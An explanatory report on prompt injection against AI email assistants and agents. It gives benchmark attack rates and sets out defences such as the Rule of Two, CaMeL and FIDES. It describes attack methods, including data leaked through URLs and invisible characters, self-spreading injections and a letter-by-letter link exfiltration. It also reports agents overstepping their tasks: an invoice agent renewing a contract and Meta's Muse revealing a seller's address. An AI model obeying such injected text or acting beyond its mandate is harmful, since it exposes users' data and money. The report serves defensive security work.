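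More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. A model's family and how its developer trained it seemed to matter more. SecAlign-70B did worse than the Claude and GPT models despite its special training.

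### The benchmark in Anthropic's system cards

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which Anthropic used to test Opus 5. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they had worked on several models. The agents faced attempts to steal private data, destroy files, take over a system or move money. Each figure is the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts.

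For Opus 5, that chance was 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it was 3.1 per cent with one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15. A single attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. Meta's Muse Spark, the best model not made by Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others as offered to the public, with any safeguards that includes, so safeguards can't explain Anthropic's lead.

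Other factors might distort the benchmark's comparison of models. Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, and the organisers of the first competition gave each company the attacks on its own models for research on robustness. A company can train a model on these attacks, as intended, but the model will then do better on similar attacks than on new ones. Models attacked in the competition behind the benchmark are also at a disadvantage, because participants tailored their attacks to them. For that reason, Anthropic warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models.

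In September, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 gave results from a larger version of the test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time with one attempt and 4.8 per cent within 15, about twice the July rates. The new attacks may not account for the whole increase, because Anthropic had also begun to run these tests with the classifiers that can hand a request to an older model. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1 and 1.0 per cent. Almost all its failures came from tasks that involved operating a screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.0 per cent for tasks with ordinary tools, the group closest to an email assistant. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

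Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

Many companies will run a mail assistant on a cheaper model than the developer's best, so the figure for the best model may not apply to them. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model made for quick, repetitive work such as sorting mail. In the July results, success rates varied widely within one model family. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4 per cent on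 GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI's own system cards contain less comparable data. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the GPT-5.5 card from April 2026 had a single section on the subject, which covered known attacks on connectors (the links between a model and services such as a mailbox) and gave a robustness score rather than an attack success rate. The earlier GPT-5.2 card also had benchmark results, but VentureBeat noted that it did not separate them by type of agent. The comparison between the companies therefore rests mostly on Gray Swan's tests as Anthropic reports them.

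### From one attempt to many

If each attack attempt has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 3.0 per cent, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts. Gray Swan measured 2.0 per cent. Rounding does not fully explain the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15 per cent per attempt would give 2.2 per cent.

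As in CAISI's tests, the formula fails because the scenarios are not equally hard. Let p₁ to pₙ be the success rates in n scenarios, and p their average. The true chance within k attempts, averaged over scenarios, is

1 − [(1 − p₁)^k + … + (1 − pₙ)^k] / n,

which is never more than 1 − (1 − p)^k and equals it only if all the rates are the same. Extra attempts add little where the agent is nearly unbreakable, and where it is weak they are partly wasted because the attacker is already in. Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were unbreakable and attempts in the last succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time. The average for one attempt would be 0.2 per cent and the average for 15 would be 2.1, close to what Gray Swan measured. The split is invented, but in a scenario that weak, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 58 per cent of the time.

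Older models show the same pattern more strongly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier set of strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
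| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

An attacker who learns between attempts would have the opposite effect, raising the measured rate above what the formula predicts. The benchmark does not measure this because its attacks were written in advance.

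An attacker can also send one message to many people. If 100,000 assistants each read one hostile email and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of obeying it, the expected number of takeovers is 200. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, it is 3,100. These averages hold whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the spread around them depends heavily on independence. If the assistants are identical and receive the same email, it may work on nearly all of them or on none. For example, if one attack in 500 always works and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random will usually take over no assistants and occasionally all 100,000, for an average of 200.

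Attackers can buy the same assistant and test an email on it before sending it to a victim. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A tested attack is therefore far more likely to succeed than the 0.2 per cent average, at least when the victim's set-up resembles the one the attacker tested.

The benchmark skips stages that can block an attack. If filters stop nine in ten of the emails and half the assistants never retrieve the ones that get through, 200 takeovers become 10. A large mailing also gives the provider more chances to notice the attack. Anthropic similarly says that repeated attempts on one target increase the chance of detection.

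### When the attacker can practise

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and help from people. In the coding tests, it makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. In July, 0.56 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. On Opus 4.8, the previous version, 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded.

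For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade. The training ran longer, used more varied attacks and again included the 40 test scenarios. This version succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 without probes and 18.21 per cent with them running. In both cases, it succeeded at least once in every scenario.

The table gives the September results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons before it answers. The last column includes probes and, in the browser test only, the rest of auto mode.

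| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.4% | not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 4.8% | not tested |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, Shade | 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
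| Browser, attacks by professional testers | 2.09% of attempts, 7 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, not a picture of real threats, since outsiders seldom know the system they are attacking or get 200 attempts. That reasoning is fair for an agent that a company has built for itself, but weaker for a popular mail assistant. Anyone can subscribe to one and practise in private as often as they like, and attackers can easily guess what users will request because so many ask for a summary of their inbox. The tests used coding tasks, however, so the success rate for email could be quite different.

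The results also change the ranking of the models. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19.47 per cent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93 per cent against Opus 5, a larger model. Probes reduced the rate greatly for Opus 5, but only to 15.76 per cent for Sonnet 5. The attacks that can fool Sonnet 5 may also be the ones that probes miss. If so, multiplying the separate failure rates of the model and the probes would not give their combined failure rate, because that calculation assumes they fail independently.

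The model a customer chooses does not always answer. Some Claude models have a classifier that detects possible cybersecurity misuse and sends suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the July coding test, Opus 5 answered every request itself. In September, with the classifier on, Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the requests, and the earlier Shade's success rate rose from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent. The rise is most likely due to the handover, which would mean that a safeguard against misuse made the attacks more successful. The higher figure is closer to what customers would experience.

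With Fable 5.1, the stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87 per cent of its attempts, but Opus 4.8 had given the answer in every successful case. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a takeover. This is encouraging about the newer model, but less so than it looks, because the classifier had already removed the requests that most resembled hacking, which may have included the strongest attacks.

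### A zero in the browser

In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection in 129 web browser environments, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compared this result with OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The safeguards account for much of the low success rate. Without them, 3.70 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, in 11 of the 129 environments. For Opus 4.8, the rate was 31.5 per cent without safeguards and 0.08 per cent with auto mode. For Mythos 5, safeguards reduced the rate from 29.7 per cent to zero, the same as for Opus 5 with safeguards. A company that puts one of these models into its own mail assistant without equivalent checks should expect a rate nearer to those measured without safeguards.

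In an earlier test of the Chrome browser extension, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. With no safeguards, the attacker beat Opus 4.5 in 8.0 per cent of attempts. The old safeguards barely lowered that rate, to 7.6 per cent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 per cent.

If the 129 environments were a random sample of the situations users meet, zero successes would still be consistent with an attacker succeeding in up to 2.3 per cent of such situations, at 95 per cent confidence. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them so that the model would always see the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the attacks were not aimed at auto mode. Anthropic called the test adaptive in July. According to its September card, the attacks in the current version of 110 environments came from tests on Claude Opus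 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to later models. The attacks had therefore evolved to beat an older model, and nobody had adjusted them to get past the two detectors.

Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had no failures with auto mode in the September version either. Fable 5 had one, after a handover to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, every successful attack in that round was in a low-severity scenario.

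OpenAI's statement was a forecast about the whole problem, so no number of failed attacks could refute it. It is consistent with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that an agent can't tell a false claim from a true one when the email is its only evidence. It does not imply that attacks will stay common, and the fall from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent on one set of attacks is a gain for anyone who faces attackers of that kind. Testing The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem would require a different experiment, in which the attacker trains against auto mode for as long as the stronger Shade trained on the coding tasks. The closest test in Anthropic's cards is the coding one with probes but no check on outgoing actions, where 18 per cent of attempts got through.

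## Limiting what the assistant can read and do

Even with Anthropic's probes running, the strongest automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 18 per cent of its attempts on coding tasks. A company that can't reduce the success rate p to zero can still reduce H, the harm a successful attack does. To do this, it assumes that an attacker will sometimes control the model, works out what the attacker could then do with the agent's tools, and removes any abilities that would allow too much harm.

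OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, but employers can accept this risk because their software caps what any one customer can receive, even when the worker believes a lie. A limit on an AI agent works the same way if ordinary software outside the model enforces it.

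Better models have not made such limits unnecessary. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a June 2026 challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to get a secret out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. In August Anthropic reported that none of 720 attacks had worked on three of its models in Claude Code, its programming agent, with auto mode on. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80 per cent of the time. Claude unpacks an archive and runs ordinary-looking code, which loads a malicious file from the archive. The model never obeys a planted instruction, so even a perfect injection detector could miss the attack. Running the agent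 in a sealed environment, with no private files and no open network connection, would leave little for the malicious file to steal and prevent it from sending data out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker uses the untrusted content to steer the agent, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An email assistant already has the first two, because a mailbox holds both private data and messages from strangers. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, even one that only loads an image, which is how EchoLeak worked.

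Vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the route the attacker used, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers. A mail reader that can't send anything and a web browser that can't see the mailbox each lack part of the trifecta, but an agent connected to both has all of it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

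- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a message or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

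The trifecta describes how data gets stolen. The Rule of Two also covers damage, because property C includes making changes as well as sending messages, and property B includes sensitive systems as well as data. Meta gives the example of an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders (leaving B and C) or keep it away from anything sensitive (leaving A and C). They could also let it read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft (leaving A and B).

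All of these versions have weak points. "Trusted senders" must mean senders the mail system has verified, since Barracuda's phishing emails showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient. Even a verified colleague may forward a stranger's text. A list of trusted recipients might well include the internal address used in the October invoice fraud. An agent with A and C but no private data can still delete or publish things, unless its developers treat everything it can change as a sensitive system.

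The rule applies to a session, which starts with an empty context. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injection from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. Persistent memory undermines this protection because a planted note can give the agent property A in every later session.

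### Harm without an outbound channel

Closing every outbound channel keeps an attacker from getting data out of the mailbox, but it doesn't stop one from deleting a message, falsifying a summary or changing a supplier's bank details. For these attacks, the attacker only has to influence the model, which happens when the model reads the attacker's email. In one Gray Swan scenario, for example, the assistant hides an urgent message from its user.

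Developers can prevent some of this by removing or weakening the assistant's tools. An assistant that can move mail to the bin but not empty it can't permanently delete anything. A payment system can reject the assistant's changes to bank details. But no permission setting prevents false summaries, because the assistant's job is to write text for the user. Meta's Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That is reasonable for a restaurant recommendation, but much less so when someone pays invoices based on a summary.

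### Privileges that depend on who wrote the text

The Rule of Two divides content into trusted and untrusted. David C recommends a finer rule, which came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who writes to a company can't search its files or send mail in its name, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If a colleague may add meetings to a shared calendar, a model reading the colleague's email may do so too. An attacker who hijacks the model then gains almost nothing, because the model can do only what the attacker could already do.

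When the context contains text from several people, the model should be able to do only what all of them may do. If P(i) is the set of actions open to author i, the model's permitted actions are

P(user) ∩ P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n).

If the assistant reads one stranger's email among thirty from colleagues, it is left with almost no permitted actions. The restriction has to last until the software clears the context, because text the model read an hour ago still affects what it writes next.

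Taken literally, the rule forbids even a summary of the day's mail, because the senders have no right to read each other's messages. But if only the user sees the summary, no sender learns what the others wrote. A workable version of the rule therefore has to restrict where the model's output can go as well as what the model can read. Architectures that track the origin of data try to do this.

### Sources, sinks and links

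OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to examine individual paths through a system. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. Engineers trace how text from a source could reach a sink, then put a control on that path. The agent can keep access to private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate, as long as every dangerous path between them has a control.

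An email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 shows why the control belongs near the sink, the point where the assistant can send information out. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and stated that the assistant was fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI argues that a filter on incoming text would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so. A check at the sink is easier, because it only has to detect that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI's check, Safe Url, either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

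OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check on web addresses. A crawler records public addresses, as a search engine does, without access to any user's conversations. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. The agent loads the page if the address is there. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. The index will almost certainly not include an address that a hijacked assistant has just created to contain a stolen password.

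OpenAI's test is stricter than a list of trusted domains, which the attacks on Copilot and Superhuman got around. In both attacks, the full address contained the stolen text, so the address should have failed OpenAI's test.

OpenAI says the check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page at an approved address may still contain false information or another injection, and the check does not cover data sent by email.

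A series of harmless addresses can also carry a secret. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that Ayush Paul exploited those links by building a site with instructions for Claude to look up the user's profile letter by letter. The site supplied every address, but the order in which Claude opened them spelled out the user's name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Each choice among 26 links reveals one letter, so eight requests are enough for an eight-letter name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. An attacker might try something similar against OpenAI's check by getting 26 such pages into the public index beforehand. Each address would then pass, so checking addresses one at a time would not stop the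 leak.

### One mailbox, four settings

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. The table applies this idea to four versions of an email assistant used by the office manager of a small building firm, whose mailbox contains client contracts, payroll files and password-reset messages. The comparison assumes that an attacker controls the model but not the software around it.

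| What the assistant may do | Worst outcome | What remains useful | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and show a plain-text summary | The manager believes a false summary and misses a deadline or pays a fake invoice | Searching, sorting and summarising | The mailbox is unchanged, but money she pays may be lost |
| Also save draft replies | She sends a draft that contains false bank details or confidential information | Most of the work of answering mail | Yes, until she sends the draft |
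| Also send to known contacts without asking | Clients receive fraudulent requests from her real address, or one client receives another's files | Routine replies and scheduling while she is away | She can send a correction, but can't take back the files or any money clients have paid |
| Use the full mailbox and make payments | The attacker copies the mailbox, takes over other accounts through password resets, pays themselves and deletes the evidence | Nearly everything, including paying bills | Deleted mail, if a backup exists; payments, sometimes; disclosure, never |

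The summary-only assistant is this safe only if the window that shows the summary doesn't load images. Otherwise the assistant can leak the mailbox's contents, as Copilot could.

When the assistant drafts an email, the manager's approval controls only whether it is sent. OpenAI gives the similar example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and warns that approval doesn't change the fact that the agent has read sensitive records, or block other ways for the data to leave. If the assistant can access only the conversation it is answering, a hijacked draft can't include the payroll.

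Letting the assistant send mail without asking is the biggest step, because the manager can no longer stop a harmful message before it goes out. "Known contacts" must mean addresses she has chosen. If it includes everyone who has ever written to her, an attacker can become a known contact by sending one email. Her contacts' assistants may also read what hers sends, which could let an injection spread. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed how an injection can spread through Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot copy them into the document it was writing, which could then infect the next one. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but Willison reports that no mitigation covers the whole class of attack.

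Backups can restore deleted mail, but "Recovery tools restore files, not privacy", according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Limits on data therefore have to take effect before any data leaves. Payments are easier to limit because software can add up the amounts. Suppose 100 hostile emails reach the assistant in a year and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of taking it over, which gives 0.4 expected takeovers. If each takeover costs £50,000, the expected loss is £20,000 a year. If the bank caps the assistant's total spending so that a takeover costs at most £500, the expected loss falls to at most £200. The model's developer would have to cut the success rate to 0.004 per cent to achieve the same reduction. The cap has to apply to total spending because an attacker could get around a limit on individual payments by making many small ones.

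### Tasks that need everything at once

Suppose a client writes from an address the firm has never seen and asks when her kitchen will be finished. To answer, the assistant has to read an email from an unknown sender, look in the firm's private schedule and send a reply. This ordinary question involves the whole trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. The assistant can't do the task if the firm removes any of them, and if the manager has to approve every reply, she does part of the work herself.

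The privilege rule helps with some of these tasks. Once the firm has confirmed who the client is, ordinary software can fetch her project record and no others, and let the assistant reply only to her. An injection in her email could then extract only her own information. This works because a programmer can foresee the question and knows which record answers it. It works less well when a supplier asks whether the firm could take a delivery earlier, because the answer depends on clients' projects and may reveal something about them.

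Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit into the Rule of Two, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A mail assistant that works while its user sleeps is one example.

An agent can also stay within the limits on its tools and still take an action outside its task. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The company may allow both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI recommends giving the agent authority only for a particular task, so that it can pay routine invoices but has to refer new commitments to someone else. This requires defining the task precisely enough for software to enforce, which is difficult for a general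 assistant.

### The limits in Dots and Muse

OpenAI's dots are always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set their own rules for a dot, and a separate check runs before it acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes the limits in OpenAI's help pages. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. OpenAI designed dots to ask before a payment or a booking, and a user can also make a dot ask before it opens each new website. OpenAI says its protections reduce the risk from malicious instructions but "do not eliminate it".

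OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four permission levels for mailboxes and other connected apps. ChatGPT can ask before it does anything, read freely but ask before making changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out all supported actions without asking. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, so an assistant on the low-risk setting may still have to ask before it sends one. The standard account-wide menu omits the last level, "Allow all", but users may be able to choose it for a single app.

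Two details weaken these limits. Since 2 December, a dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves, and it stays signed in until the session expires. If a user approves a login for one errand, an injection that arrives later in the session can also use that access. Users also can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, so someone who suspects that a hostile email has planted one can't check.

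Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine in the cloud. The agent and its tools run in an isolated part of that machine, and the security software runs outside that part. The agent never sees real passwords, and everything it exchanges with the outside world passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

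Hiding the passwords stops an attacker from copying them and using them elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still act as a confused deputy and misuse accounts that it can already operate. Muse can read strangers' text, see private data and act, so under Meta's own Rule of Two it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card. When an action needs no approval, safety depends heavily on Sentinel, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes as a second agent that monitors the first. Mathrubhumi also reports that prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in pre-launch tests. If Sentinel's decisions come from a model, an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

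*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how a user, Matt Robb, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb didn't realise anyone was coming. Meta began an investigation, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation Robb had already given. The buyer doesn't appear to have attacked anything, but the sale itself required Muse to read a stranger's messages, use private information and reply. The approval rule for purchases didn't help because Robb was selling, and he couldn't take back his address once the buyer had it.

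## Separating the agent's plan from the content it reads

Limiting an email assistant's tools protects the mailbox by reducing what the assistant can do. Some researchers have tried to preserve more of its usefulness by controlling which model reads the mail. In their designs, the model that chooses the tools never receives text from strangers, so instructions in an email can't reach it. Ordinary software enforces this separation, so the protection doesn't depend on any model detecting an injection.

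### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email from the controller, which stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model requests this. An injection might take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can only write text, and the privileged model never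 reads what it writes. Willison allowed an exception for answers that software can check against a fixed list, such as a choice between "invoice" and "newsletter".

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and more awkward to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, so an attacker who persuades the user to paste hostile text into a request can reach the model with the tools.

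### Sending Bob his file

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap in the design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. As Willison explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the privileged model in CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. For the request "send Bob the file he asked for in his last email", the program might look like this:

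```
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file does he want?", email)
address = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", email)
file    = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The program has the same five steps whatever the email contains. Hostile text can't add a step that deletes mail or sends a second message, but it can change the values those steps use. Suppose Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, or someone has faked Bob's address. The hostile text could make the quarantined model answer the first question with "payroll" and the second with the attacker's address. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model would choose the right steps without seeing these values, and the controller would send the payroll to the attacker.

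CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is tagged as untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, the assistant may send mail without asking the user only if the recipient is a known, trusted address. The attacker's address fails that test, so the user has to approve the message or stop it.

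A better program would take Bob's address from the user's contacts. The attacker then couldn't choose the recipient, but could still choose the file and have the payroll sent to Bob. To catch this, the policy has to compare the file's tags with the recipient. If Bob isn't allowed to read the payroll, the interpreter stops the message. This rule will also stop many honest requests, because people often ask for a file because they don't have access to it.

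Some swaps get past both rules. If Bob may read both the current contract and an abandoned draft, an attacker can make the assistant send him the draft. A stricter policy could require the file's name to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant could not carry out this request unaided, because the name is in the email.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks some actions based on those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the idea to the ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses one step at a time.

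Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent makes from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. For a combination of x and y, the list contains only those who may read both:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose Alice emails the user and Carol, and Dave separately emails the user and Carol. Only the user and Carol may read a summary of the two emails, so the assistant may send it to Carol but not to Alice. The previous section's privilege rule takes a similar intersection over everyone who wrote part of a text, but FIDES uses the intersection to limit where the data may go, so the user can still have the summary.

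FIDES checks two policies before a tool runs. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data. A message containing data d may go to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(d).

The second policy ensures that the data reaches only people who could have read it anyway. By itself, it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send something.

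If the model reads an untrusted email directly, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the first policy blocks most useful actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted fields in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern, and leaves trusted fields visible. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents.

Some tasks depend on what the untrusted content says. A user might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. In FIDES, the planning model can open the variable that holds the emails, but it can then no longer take consequential actions. It can instead ask a quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and software restricts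 the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and the names and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a designer might reasonably let the agent act on it. The attacker can still make the answer false and choose what appears in the calendar. Ten yes-or-no answers can together distinguish 1,024 cases, so a policy that accepts them needs to limit their number as well as their length. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests, so their results don't measure how well the method works.

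### Six patterns compared

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend limiting what agents can do, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to apply this principle.

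| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
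| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which the agent then combines with the others | Make the model misjudge the document that contains it |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by name, while a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values, where no policy catches them |
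| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through retrieved data, since the pattern guards against hostile text in the request |

Map-reduce suits jobs such as finding this month's invoices among a thousand files. A separate model looks at each file and answers yes or no, so an attacker who writes a malicious file can at worst get it counted as an invoice. They could do the same by sending a fake invoice.

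For email assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely get in the way, because the choice and order of actions should seldom depend on what strangers write. But one of their own examples shows that an attack can succeed without changing the plan. The user tells the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, using the user's recent mail, so the plan must include a search of the mailbox and a reply to the sender. A malicious sender can inject instructions that make the assistant search for something more sensitive and hide it in the reply in invisible characters. The plan doesn't prevent this, because it includes every step and the reply goes to the recipient the user chose. FIDES's rule about readers would stop that reply, but it would also stop an honest one whenever the sender had no right to read the emails it drew on.

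### What the guarantees cost

Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 tasks and plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

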